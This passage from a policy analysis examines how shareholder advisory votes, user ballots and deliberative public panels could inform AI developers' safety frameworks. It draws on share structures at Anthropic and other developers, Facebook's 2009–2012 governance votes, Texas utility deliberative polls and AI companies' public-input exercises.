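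Investors also distinguish between AI resolutions at the same company. At Microsoft in 2025, a proposal on data centres in countries with poor human rights records received 27.48%, about twice as much as the proposal on AI data. At least half of the votes for the first must have come from shareholders who did not support the second. The published totals do not show why, but the data centre proposal concerned specific places and identifiable victims, which may have made the risk seem more concrete. Sister Susan Francois, a campaigner who helped file a similar human rights proposal at the data analysis software company Palantir, says that 56% of investors other than insiders supported it.

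There is little evidence that minority votes on AI have changed what companies disclose. In June 2026, six months after 26% of votes had supported the human rights proposal, Microsoft published a summary of its review of how the Israeli military used its services. But it had started the review after press reports of misuse, so the vote may have made no difference. The investors behind the proposal said the summary did not explain the review's methods or specific findings, and they filed the proposal again.

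Negotiation has a clearer record. In 2022, a Catholic congregation asked Microsoft to report on whether its lobbying matched its stated principles on issues including AI. The congregation withdrew the proposal before the vote when Microsoft promised to disclose more, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022). Chesser reached his agreement on filing rights in a similar way.

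Companies may grant such requests mainly because they are inexpensive to meet. A yearly advisory vote would also cost a developer little, so an investor might get one by negotiating even if a resolution would have failed. But the investor's bargaining power depends on being able to put the resolution on the ballot, so a developer that expected the SEC to repeal Rule 14a-8 would have less reason to make a deal.

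## Who holds the votes at each AI developer

Until 2026, one objection to shareholder votes on safety frameworks was that several leading developers had no public shareholders. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon traded on the stock market, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI belonged to their founders, employees and private investors. Two listings have removed much of that objection. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and listed in June. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, in what KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) calls the biggest initial public offering (IPO) in history. Most of the large American developers now have public shareholders, but at most of these companies a few people can outvote them.

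OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said it might wait, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). By 1 December the expected date had slipped to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to safety concerns. Investors had also shown less interest than OpenAI expected in its latest funding round, so safety may not be the only reason.

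Outside the United States, the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Mistral, in France, and DeepSeek, in China, are not known to have listed. By METR's count, twelve companies had a safety framework in December 2025. None of these four was among them, so their shareholders might first have to ask for a framework before they could vote on one. Chinese company law lets holders of 1% of the shares put a proposal to a general meeting, but only on a matter within the meeting's powers, so a request for an advisory vote could meet the same objection as in Delaware.

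### What a private company would have to replace

Private companies hold shareholder votes too. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that, two months before it listed, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give its co-founders a majority of the votes. But a private company that wanted an informative vote on its safety framework would need substitutes for several things that a listing provides.

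| What a listing provides | What could replace it at a private company |
|---|---|
| A proxy statement | A duty to send voters the framework, the changes and the reasons for them by a set date |
| A right to propose resolutions | A clause that lets holders of, say, 1% of the shares put an advisory question to the others |
| A published count | A promise to publish the votes for and against, with an outside firm to check them |
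| Proxy advisers | An independent review of the framework, which the company pays for and sends to every voter |
| A share price | The price investors offer in funding rounds and in sales of employees' shares |

The company could put these duties in its charter or in a contract with its investors. The charter is better, because a Delaware company has to file it publicly and normally needs a shareholder vote to amend it. Investor agreements are usually confidential, and the parties can waive a clause without telling anyone.

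Funding rounds, in the last row of the table, are the weakest substitute because they happen only occasionally, but they can still be informative. When investors held back, OpenAI cut its target from at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. None of these measures would make the voters independent, because a private company largely chooses who may buy its shares. A developer that sold shares only to investors who liked its safety policy or did not care about it could expect a favourable vote.

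### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock (A, E, F, N and T). The public can buy only Class A, which carries one vote per share.

A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters at Anthropic. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven of the company's founders. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the share votes on shareholder proposals generally and in the election of every director not chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It would therefore also vote on a resolution about the safety framework. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that the share's weight adjusts at each vote, so Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more Class A stock. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the structure would let them keep control even after giving away 98%, as Lichtenberg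 (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can normally decide how to use the Class F share. If there is no majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, provided enough members take part. A yes-or-no vote can fail to produce a majority only if one of the seven abstains, is absent or has left.

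Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which carries no vote on ordinary resolutions, so the trust could not vote on a safety framework alongside the other shareholders. The trust instead elects and removes four of the seven directors. By October 2026 four of the trust's five seats were filled, one by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trustees must serve the company's public purpose and not any group of beneficiaries, and they receive advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trust-appointed directors first became a majority of the board in April 2026, as Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in a forum comment.

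Critics have long doubted that the trust could defy investors. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that made a similar point about a supermajority of investors. Under the current rules, outside investors cannot abolish the trust without the agreement of all seven co-founders. The founders could abolish it without outside investors if the Class F share counts towards the shareholder majority that the rules also require.

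Employees also have their own class of shares. In September, Business Standard relayed a report that Anthropic planned to give them shares with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The October filing included the class as Class E, which is for employees other than the co-founders and carries votes on limited matters but no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* still listed it just before the shares began trading. Class E would not give employees a vote on the safety framework, because Class A and Class F together account for all the votes on general matters. Employees who own Class A shares can vote them like any other holder.

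The founders' majority could end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A holders would then decide advisory votes, and the trust would keep its board seats. But the board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders could vote against only some of the directors each year if the board ignored an advisory vote.

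### Control at the other developers

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's business through its power to appoint and remove the business's directors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the business and Microsoft held about 27%, but later funding rounds have changed these stakes.

OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that, on safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The directors could therefore treat an advisory vote by shareholders as evidence about risk, but they could not lawfully weaken a safeguard because shareholders wanted higher profits. This arrangement may not last. Fortune quotes a sceptic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement should the company's structure prevent an IPO at a reasonable valuation.

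| Company | Who controls it | Could outside shareholders win an advisory vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders have 50.1% of general votes; the trust elects most of the board | Only if the founders agree, or cannot form a majority |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | No public shareholders yet |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Only with Musk's support |
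| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Only with Zuckerberg's support |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly over half of the votes | Only with the founders' support |
| Microsoft | Nobody; each share has one vote | Yes |
| Amazon | Nobody; Jeff Bezos is the largest individual holder, with under 10% | Yes |

Outside shareholders can therefore win a vote only at Microsoft and Amazon, and they would need support from the large index fund managers, who have backed few resolutions of this kind.

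Founder control is also becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors in technology companies have had little financial reason to object. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, since successful founders are probably better placed to demand it.

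### Calculating the outside vote

At a company with a controlling holder, the official result can look like a rejection even when most other shareholders are in favour. Suppose Anthropic's shareholders vote on a resolution for a yearly vote on the safety framework. Holders of 80% of the Class A shares support it, and the founders use the Class F share to oppose it. Support is 80% of 49.9%, or 39.9% of the total vote, and the resolution fails.

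Even this example needs some of the founders to vote against their own Class F position, because they also own Class A stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts their holdings at about 3.2% each after the IPO, or roughly 22% of the class between them. If they voted all of it against the resolution, support from every other shareholder would amount to at most 78% of the Class A votes, or less than 39% of the total.

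Low turnout would make the result look even worse. The prospectus seems to set Class F's weight as a share of all the votes that shareholders could cast, not of those they do cast. If holders voted only three quarters of Class A shares, those shares would supply 37.4 votes for every 50.1 from Class F. Support from 80% of them would then be 34% of the votes cast.

These figures matter because the usual benchmarks for an advisory vote are percentages of the total vote. A shareholder resolution needs 25% to return to the ballot after three votes. At Anthropic, that would take about 65% of the outside vote if every shareholder voted and the founders all opposed the resolution. On executive pay, boards start to worry when 30% of votes go against them, which at Anthropic would take more than three quarters of the outside vote.

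The same arithmetic works in reverse when a company publishes only a total. One shareholder proposal at Alphabet received 4.5% of all votes cast and an estimated 11.9% of outsiders' votes. If the insiders all opposed it, every vote in favour came from outsiders, so outsiders cast about 38% of the votes (4.5 ÷ 11.9). Page and Brin hold slightly more than half of the possible votes but a larger share of the votes cast, because many outsiders do not vote.

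Alphabet's 2025 resolution on the use of outside data in AI got 12.37% of the vote. If outsiders cast 38% of the votes that year too, about a third of their votes supported it. At Microsoft, where no insider controls the vote, the same request got 13.36%. The official results are nearly identical, but outside shareholders at Alphabet were apparently more than twice as likely to vote in favour as shareholders at Microsoft.

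At Meta, outsiders can cast at most about 40% of the votes. The 2026 proposal for a yearly vote on executive pay received 27.1%, so at least two thirds of outside votes supported it, unless Zuckerberg voted for it. The AI data proposal at the same meeting received 10.2%, which implies support from at least a quarter of outside votes. These are estimates, and outside support was lower if some employees or directors voted in favour.

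### Investors who are also suppliers, customers or rivals

Even without the founders' votes, some shareholders have interests beyond the value of their shares, because they also sell computing power to AI developers or compete with them. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A long pause in training could reduce both the value of a supplier's stake in Anthropic and its sales to the company. The supplier might therefore vote against a strict commitment to pause that an ordinary shareholder would accept.

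Google owns about 13.7% of Anthropic and also runs a rival developer, Google DeepMind. It might support strict rules for Anthropic because they would slow a competitor, or oppose them because regulators might then expect the same of Google.

Anthropic's share classes keep most of this conflict out of the vote count. Amazon owns about 14.7% of the company, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. But Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian article relaying TechCrunch, reports that Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no vote unless the law requires one. The shares gain a vote only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

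Google and six other technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD, also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the IPO. Google's $10 billion is again in non-voting stock. Even if all the shares bought by the other six carried votes, their $16 billion would buy about 193 million shares at the $83 offering price, less than 3% of Class A. At a developer without non-voting stock, a published count that separated suppliers and rivals from other shareholders would likewise show how the other shareholders voted.

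Index funds have a less obvious conflict, because they own shares in most of the listed developers. Suppose a pause would cost Anthropic $50 billion and its listed rivals would gain $30 billion. A fund that owned 1% of every company would lose $500 million on Anthropic but gain $300 million on its rivals, a net loss of $200 million. Such a fund has more reason to accept caution at one developer than a shareholder who holds shares only in that developer, and even more reason to favour rules that bind all developers. However, it also owns shares in chipmakers, which would lose from a general slowdown. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100, which many funds track, within weeks of listing.

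### Laboratories inside larger companies

At Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, the laboratory that builds the models is one part of a much larger business. People buy Alphabet shares mainly for its advertising and cloud computing businesses, and many SpaceX shareholders presumably invested for the rockets and satellites. These shareholders have less reason than Anthropic's to study a safety framework, and they are less likely to vote against a director over it. They also can't learn much about the framework from the share price, because other news about the parent company will usually affect the price more.

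Alphabet's shareholders are still a sensible electorate for a vote on Google DeepMind's safety framework. A disaster involving one of the laboratory's models would expose all of Alphabet to lawsuits and regulation, and Alphabet's board has authority over the laboratory. The very different results of Microsoft's AI resolutions suggest that shareholders in large companies can also judge narrow questions. The ballot would need a separate question that names the laboratory's framework, because a question about "responsible AI" in general could cover anything from hiring software to weapons risks.

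Advisory votes leave a bigger gap when one company owns part of another developer. Amazon's shareholders bear some of the risk of Anthropic's models through Amazon's stake, which is worth more than $100 billion, but neither they nor Amazon can vote on Anthropic's framework. The shareholders could ask Amazon's board to raise the matter privately with Anthropic, but they would probably never learn what was said.

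### What public benefit status gives the people affected

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these interests protects directors who accept a costly safeguard, because they can defend the decision without showing that it will raise profits.

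Public benefit corporation status gives the people affected very little power. They have no vote, and Delaware's statute says that directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the company. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing made such a lawsuit far more feasible. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion, but at the IPO price about 24,000 shares are enough to meet the $2 million threshold. A member of the public who feared that a weaker framework would make a biological attack more likely would still have to find a shareholder willing to sue.

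The statute also requires the company to report to shareholders, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. A developer could include its safety framework in this report and ask shareholders to approve it. But shareholders would then be judging how well the company had treated other people. Directors must weigh those people's interests, but the statute gives directors no way to find out what those people think. A ballot of users or the public could show them.

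Benefit status can also disappear. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up the status in 2024, before SpaceX bought it.

### Whether a controlling holder makes the vote useless

Anthropic warns Class A shareholders in its prospectus that they generally cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Shareholders lose less by being outvoted on an advisory resolution than on a binding one, because the board would not have to act on an advisory resolution even if it passed. But the founders can still defeat the resolution, and a board may find it easier to dismiss one that failed with 39.9% of the vote than one that passed with 80%, even though both figures reflect the same opinion among Class A shareholders.

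Outside shareholders' votes have sometimes mattered at controlled companies, as they did in the pay votes at the largest Italian companies. Anthropic's structure resembles Palantir's, according to a report relayed by Business Standard. A campaigner reported that most outside votes at Palantir supported the human rights proposal, a result that would be far more informative to other investors than the official total.

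Founders also need outsiders' money. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, but most of its commitments fall due later. If it has to sell more shares, the Class F share gives no power to make investors buy them, and a large outside vote against the framework could raise the cost of new capital. This pressure seems weak for now, since IPO investors knew they would have no control and still paid more than the price range Anthropic first proposed.

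The trust may be a more promising audience. The four directors it appointed are a majority of the board, which approves changes to the safety framework, and the trustees can replace them without asking the founders. The trustees have no duty to do what shareholders want and would have good reason to disregard a vote for weaker safeguards. But if most outside shareholders said that Anthropic should not drop a commitment without notice, the trustees could raise this when the board next consulted them. Shareholders cannot apply the same pressure themselves. Vas Narasimhan, one of the two safety and risk committee members whom KSL names, is a trust appointee, so Class A holders have no vote on his seat.

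Founder control benefits safety if shareholders would otherwise use their votes to demand faster releases. Anthropic's prospectus says that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. An advisory vote would preserve the benefit of founder control because the founders could refuse such demands, but it would offer no protection if the founders themselves wanted weaker safeguards.

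Anthropic's founders could remove most of the distortion by agreeing that, in advisory votes on the safety framework, the Class F votes will be divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The company already does this when the founders cannot form a majority. In the earlier example, the official result would then be 80% in favour instead of 39.9%, and the board could still say no. Meta and Alphabet could achieve much the same by publishing the outside vote next to the total, so that shareholders need not estimate it.

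## Votes by users and panels of the public

Founders cannot outvote everyone else in a ballot of a company's users or the general public. People who own no shares but would suffer if a safeguard failed could also take part. But the company would have to find out who the voters are and whether nonvoters share their views.

Facebook, Meta's social network, held three user votes on its data policy between 2009 and 2012. In *A Democracy called Facebook?*, Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos write that they know of no other attempt on this scale to involve social media users in making a company's data policy.

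### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they had left the site. Users protested, and Facebook backed down. On 26 February, Facebook (2009) announced that users would be able to comment and vote on its policies, though not on its products. If more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change, the company would hold a vote. The result would bind Facebook if more than 30% of active users voted, and would otherwise be advisory.

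Julius Harper, who had helped to organise the protests, praised the plan in Facebook's press release. But Greenemeier reported in *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?* that Harper and other users also suspected the promise was hollow, because millions of people were unlikely to vote on any one issue.

| Vote | Choice | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind | Result | Facebook's decision |
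|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New governing documents or the old terms | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | 60 million | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | Revised documents or the existing ones | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% for the existing documents | Adopted the revisions |
| December 2012 | Further revisions, including an end to voting, or the existing documents | 668,872 | 0.06% | 318 million | 88% for the existing documents | Adopted the revisions |

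The new documents that Facebook users voted on in April 2009 included the right to vote on later changes. Turnout was only 0.32%, but Facebook said it would treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook also said it would consider lowering the 30% threshold, according to a statement in Consumerist's *Facebook Voting Has Ended; New Terms Being Considered Despite Small Turnout* (2009). The threshold was still 30% in 2012. Some researchers had already dismissed the vote as "democracy theatre", according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. They thought Facebook wanted the appearance of user involvement to ward off criticism.

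Over the next three years, only two of eleven proposals attracted the 7,000 comments needed for a vote. One, which Facebook put to a vote in June 2012, explained in more detail how the company stored information on phones and showed advertisements. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had set up a website to collect the comments. Although 87% of voters chose the existing documents, Facebook adopted the new ones. Facebook said in a statement, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, that it had "considered a number of factors", but did not name them.

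In November 2012, Facebook proposed to end the votes. The proposal also covered message settings and data sharing with Instagram, which Facebook had bought. Users had to accept or reject the whole package. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing documents. Schrage (2012), Facebook's vice president for communications and policy, replied in *Our Site Governance Vote* that less than 1% of users had taken part and that the company would adopt the changes.

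Facebook followed the voters when they agreed with it and overruled them both times they disagreed. Comments may have had more effect than votes. According to *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), the company had received more than 150,000 comments by June 2012 and made dozens of substantive changes in response. Engelmann and colleagues, however, thought the comments had little or no influence on decisions. In December, Schrage's example of a response to comments was new language clarifying how Facebook would share data with affiliated companies, but this did not remove the change that users opposed.

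### Why Facebook ended the votes

In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012) explained that Facebook's main reason for proposing to end user votes was that the 7,000-comment trigger encouraged users to send many comments rather than good ones. Engelmann and colleagues found evidence of this problem in 5,269 comments from around the final vote, many of which were copied and pasted. Some users posted declarations forbidding Facebook to use their data, apparently believing that these had legal force.

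As Facebook grew, it also became easier to trigger a vote and harder to make the result binding, as eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out. In 2009, about one user in 29,000 had to comment to trigger a vote, compared with about one in 150,000 by the end of 2012. Over the same period, the turnout needed for a binding result rose from 60 million to 318 million. Facebook could have adjusted both thresholds without abolishing the vote.

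Schrage also argued that Facebook now answered to others. Since 2009 it had listed on the stock market, accepted regular privacy audits in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, and been audited by Ireland's data protection regulator. Unlike users, the regulators could compel Facebook to act. But regulators check whether a company obeys the law, and users may object to a policy that is legal.

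Engelmann and colleagues blame Facebook for much of the low turnout. The company cut the comment period from 30 days to 14 or 7 for some proposals, and users had to find a separate app to vote. Some users found the notice in a spam folder after voting had closed. Facebook says it publicised the votes in emails and news feeds, and Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* reports that more than a billion people received an email about the last vote. Better publicity would surely have helped, but reaching 30% would have required nearly 500 times the turnout.

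ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so under Facebook's rule a vote on OpenAI's safety framework would bind the company only if more than 360 million people took part. About 3.8 million people would vote if the turnout rate matched that of Facebook's first vote, and about 760,000 if it matched that of the last. A developer that copied the rule would almost certainly never have to follow the result of a vote.

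An advisory vote doesn't need a quorum, but Facebook had reason to question whether the voters represented all users. The result would have been accurate to about 0.1 percentage points if Facebook had chosen its 668,872 voters at random. Because the voters chose themselves, it could be much further off. Opponents of the changes cast 88% of the votes, but the count alone can't rule out that they were only 40% of all users and were 11 times as likely to vote as supporters.

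### What an open online ballot needs

A company that invites all its users to vote has to make sure that each person gets one vote. It can count accounts, but one person can open several and several people can share one. Facebook limited its first vote to users who had been active on 25 February 2009, the day before it announced the system. This stopped people from opening new accounts in order to vote, but it did not address fake accounts that already existed.

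Fake accounts distort a vote more when turnout is low. If 750,000 real users split evenly on a safety framework, 100,000 fake votes against it would raise the opposition from 50% to about 56%. AI agents that can operate a web browser make such an attack cheaper, and people voting on ChatGPT's safeguards would have easy access to them.

The company could ask voters for a passport or another official document. This would exclude people who have none and discourage those who do not want an AI company to hold a copy. Linking votes to identities could also deter employees of the company's customers, or people in authoritarian countries, from voting freely. An outside firm could check identities and tell the company only that a voter was eligible. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded World, a project that scans people's irises to prove that they are human, but OpenAI's use of it would almost certainly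 raise a question about his interests.

An audit of the count would not solve this problem. Facebook hired an independent auditor in 2012, and nobody seems to have disputed its figures, but confirming that 668,872 accounts voted does not establish how many people voted.

Organised groups are harder to deal with, because campaigning is a legitimate part of any election. Schrems's supporters were real users with a real complaint, and the June 2012 vote would not have happened without them. A company that discounted their votes as coordinated could discount any opposition in the same way. A company can reasonably exclude votes from automated accounts and from people paid to vote, but it would need to publish the rules in advance and let someone else apply them.

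Language affects who takes part and what they vote on. Facebook translated its 2009 documents into several of the site's most popular languages. Schrems's website was available only in English and German, and Engelmann and colleagues found its slogans in those two languages but not in Spanish. Safety frameworks also depend on exact wording, so if one translation says the company "will" pause and another says it "may", users are voting on different commitments.

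Even a secure ballot of users, like a vote of shareholders, would leave out many of the people a framework is meant to protect.

### How a deliberative panel works

A deliberative panel avoids most of these problems because its organisers choose the voters. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one well-known version, the deliberative poll. The organisers invite people at random and, from those who accept, select a group that resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. The members complete a questionnaire, then receive briefing materials that people on different sides of the issue have checked for balance. They discuss the issue in small moderated groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. Each member then answers the questionnaire again in private.

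The two questionnaires show how panel members' opinions changed after they learned more. This partly answers the objection that the public knows too little to judge a safety framework. Panel members cannot become experts in biology or computer security in a weekend, but they can hear what the company promises, what that would cost and why critics think the promises are inadequate.

A random sample of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, which means that 95 samples out of 100 will give a result within about 3 points of what the organisers would have found by asking everybody. If opinion is evenly divided, the calculation is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 0.031. A panel of 100 has an error of about 10 points. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 people can represent a country about as accurately as a city.

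A panel's margin of error covers only chance in who is selected. Suppose the public is evenly divided over a commitment to pause, but people who favour it are twice as likely to accept an invitation to join the panel. About 67% of the panel will favour it, an error of 17 points. Matching the panel to the population by age and education corrects this only if those characteristics explain the difference in acceptance rates.

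Discussion adds another source of error, because people in the same small group hear the same arguments and influence each other. If 1,000 people meet in groups of ten and their final answers are slightly correlated within each group (0.05), the margin of error grows from 3.1 to about 3.7 percentage points. A biased briefing could distort the result far more, because it would push every group in the same direction. A developer should therefore not write the briefing alone, particularly when it is asking people to approve its own work.

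A panel's final answer also differs from public opinion, because it estimates what people would think if they had all read the briefing and joined the discussion. Most people will not have done so, and they may not accept an answer reached by 1,000 strangers.

### The Texas utility polls

In the 1990s, Texas electricity companies used deliberative polls to make a decision similar to an AI developer's choice of safeguards. They had to choose between coal, gas, wind and energy saving to meet future demand, which involved both technical forecasts and judgements about cost and pollution. The state's Public Utility Commission required the companies to consult customers when they drew up their plans. Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies did so with deliberative polls, most of which brought together around 200 customers for a weekend.

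Across the eight polls, the average share of customers willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% before the discussions to 84% afterwards. Several companies then added wind power to their plans. In 1999, the Texas legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity within ten years, and the state later produced more wind power than any other. The polls were only one cause, since federal tax credits also made wind farms more profitable.

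The customers' advice was not binding, but a company could not easily ignore it. The commission reviewed the companies' plans, and commissioners attended the polls and answered customers' questions. They had seen what informed customers wanted, so a company that proposed something else would have had to explain why. The companies also had a commercial reason to listen, because the commission would be more likely to let them recover the cost of wind power if customers had said they would pay for it.

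No American regulator has to approve an AI developer's safety framework, so a developer that held a panel could ignore the result unless it had promised to publish it and respond. Another difference is that the Texas customers offered to pay for what they asked for, whereas a panel of the public could ask for a long pause in AI development, which the company's shareholders would pay for.

### What AI developers have asked the public

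Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on *Collective Constitutional AI* in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot's behaviour and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the most popular principles and trained a research model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own list. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company later used one of the public's principles to train a model that it released.

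OpenAI began by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop and test ways of gathering "democratic inputs" on how AI should behave. The teams tried online discussions and software for finding statements that people with opposing views can accept. The grants produced prototypes, and OpenAI then formed a team to work on public input. However, it had not promised to adopt any rule the participants favoured.

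In 2025, OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

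Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because they feared that more permissive rules could enable mass manipulation. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English, so the 3-point sampling error for a random sample does not apply. The 80% figure also depends on how the AI model interpreted the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might have ranked the answers differently.

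Meta's Community Forums come closest to deliberative polls. For the 2023 forum on generative AI, Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should give advice and how far they should behave like humans. Ovadya and colleagues say the forums inform Meta's policies and product decisions, but outsiders can't easily trace a particular change to them.

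None of these exercises concerned the capability thresholds or safeguards in a safety framework. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates the Model Spec from the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Model Spec contains some safety rules that users cannot override, such as a ban on helping to make a bomb. But OpenAI said in 2025 that public input was less likely to change rules with more authority, so the participants had the least influence over the rules closest to a safety framework.

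No developer appears to have run a comparable exercise on its safety framework in 2026. OpenAI says it is still investing in public input, but its own staff propose and approve changes to the Model Spec.

Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the public could decide safety thresholds. They think the case for public decisions is strongest when a decision burdens outsiders, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of consulting them. A threshold for biological weapons meets all three conditions more clearly than a chatbot's tone does. Developers may have started by consulting the public on chatbot behaviour because people can compare two answers without briefing, and because a popular change to a chatbot's manners is unlikely to delay a product.

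### How much power each exercise gave away

Ovadya and colleagues also propose six "Democracy Levels" that measure how much power an organisation has transferred to the public. At Level 0, the organisation decides alone. At Level 1, it chooses when to consult people and what to ask, and interprets their advice as it likes. At Level 2, the public produces a finished decision, which the organisation must carry out unless it amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance. At Level 3, the public's decisions are binding. At Level 4, a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met, and at Level 5 the public also controls when and how these processes run.

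They place Anthropic's and Meta's exercises at Level 1. The other ratings in the table follow from the same definitions.

| Exercise | What participants contributed | What the company controlled | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's votes, as promised | A binding yes or no if over 30% voted, triggered by 7,000 comments | The text of each proposal | Close to 4 |
| Facebook's votes, in practice | An advisory yes or no | The text and the final decision | 1 |
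| Texas utility polls | Preferences after a briefing and discussion | The plan, subject to the regulator | 1 |
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | Principles, and votes on them | Editing, and whether to use the result | 1 |
| OpenAI's grants | Tests of methods for public input | All decisions about its policies | 0 or 1 |
| OpenAI's 2025 public input | Rankings of answers, with reasons | The questions, the proposals and the final decision | 1 |
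| Meta's Community Forums | Preferences after a briefing and discussion | The subject and the final decision | 1 |

The levels measure formal power, which can differ greatly from influence. The Texas polls were at Level 1, but they helped change what the companies built because a regulator was watching. Facebook promised its users far more formal power but gave them less influence. A high level also does not guarantee that a process represents the public. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, makes binding decisions about individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues place these decisions at Level 4, but Meta did not design the board to be representative.

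An advisory vote on a safety framework would normally be at Level 1. A developer could move it towards Level 2 by asking a panel to accept or reject a finished text and stating beforehand the grounds on which it might overrule the panel, such as a conflict with the law or a newly discovered security flaw. Ovadya and colleagues say Anthropic could have done something similar in 2023 by setting its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles in advance. They also warn against giving a poorly designed process too much power, since a company could then be stuck with a bad decision.

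Two proposals from 2026 would make it harder for developers to ignore the public. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would study AI for three months and then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out a model's values. Developers that used none of them would lose access to federal contracts. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to consider how fast the technology should advance.

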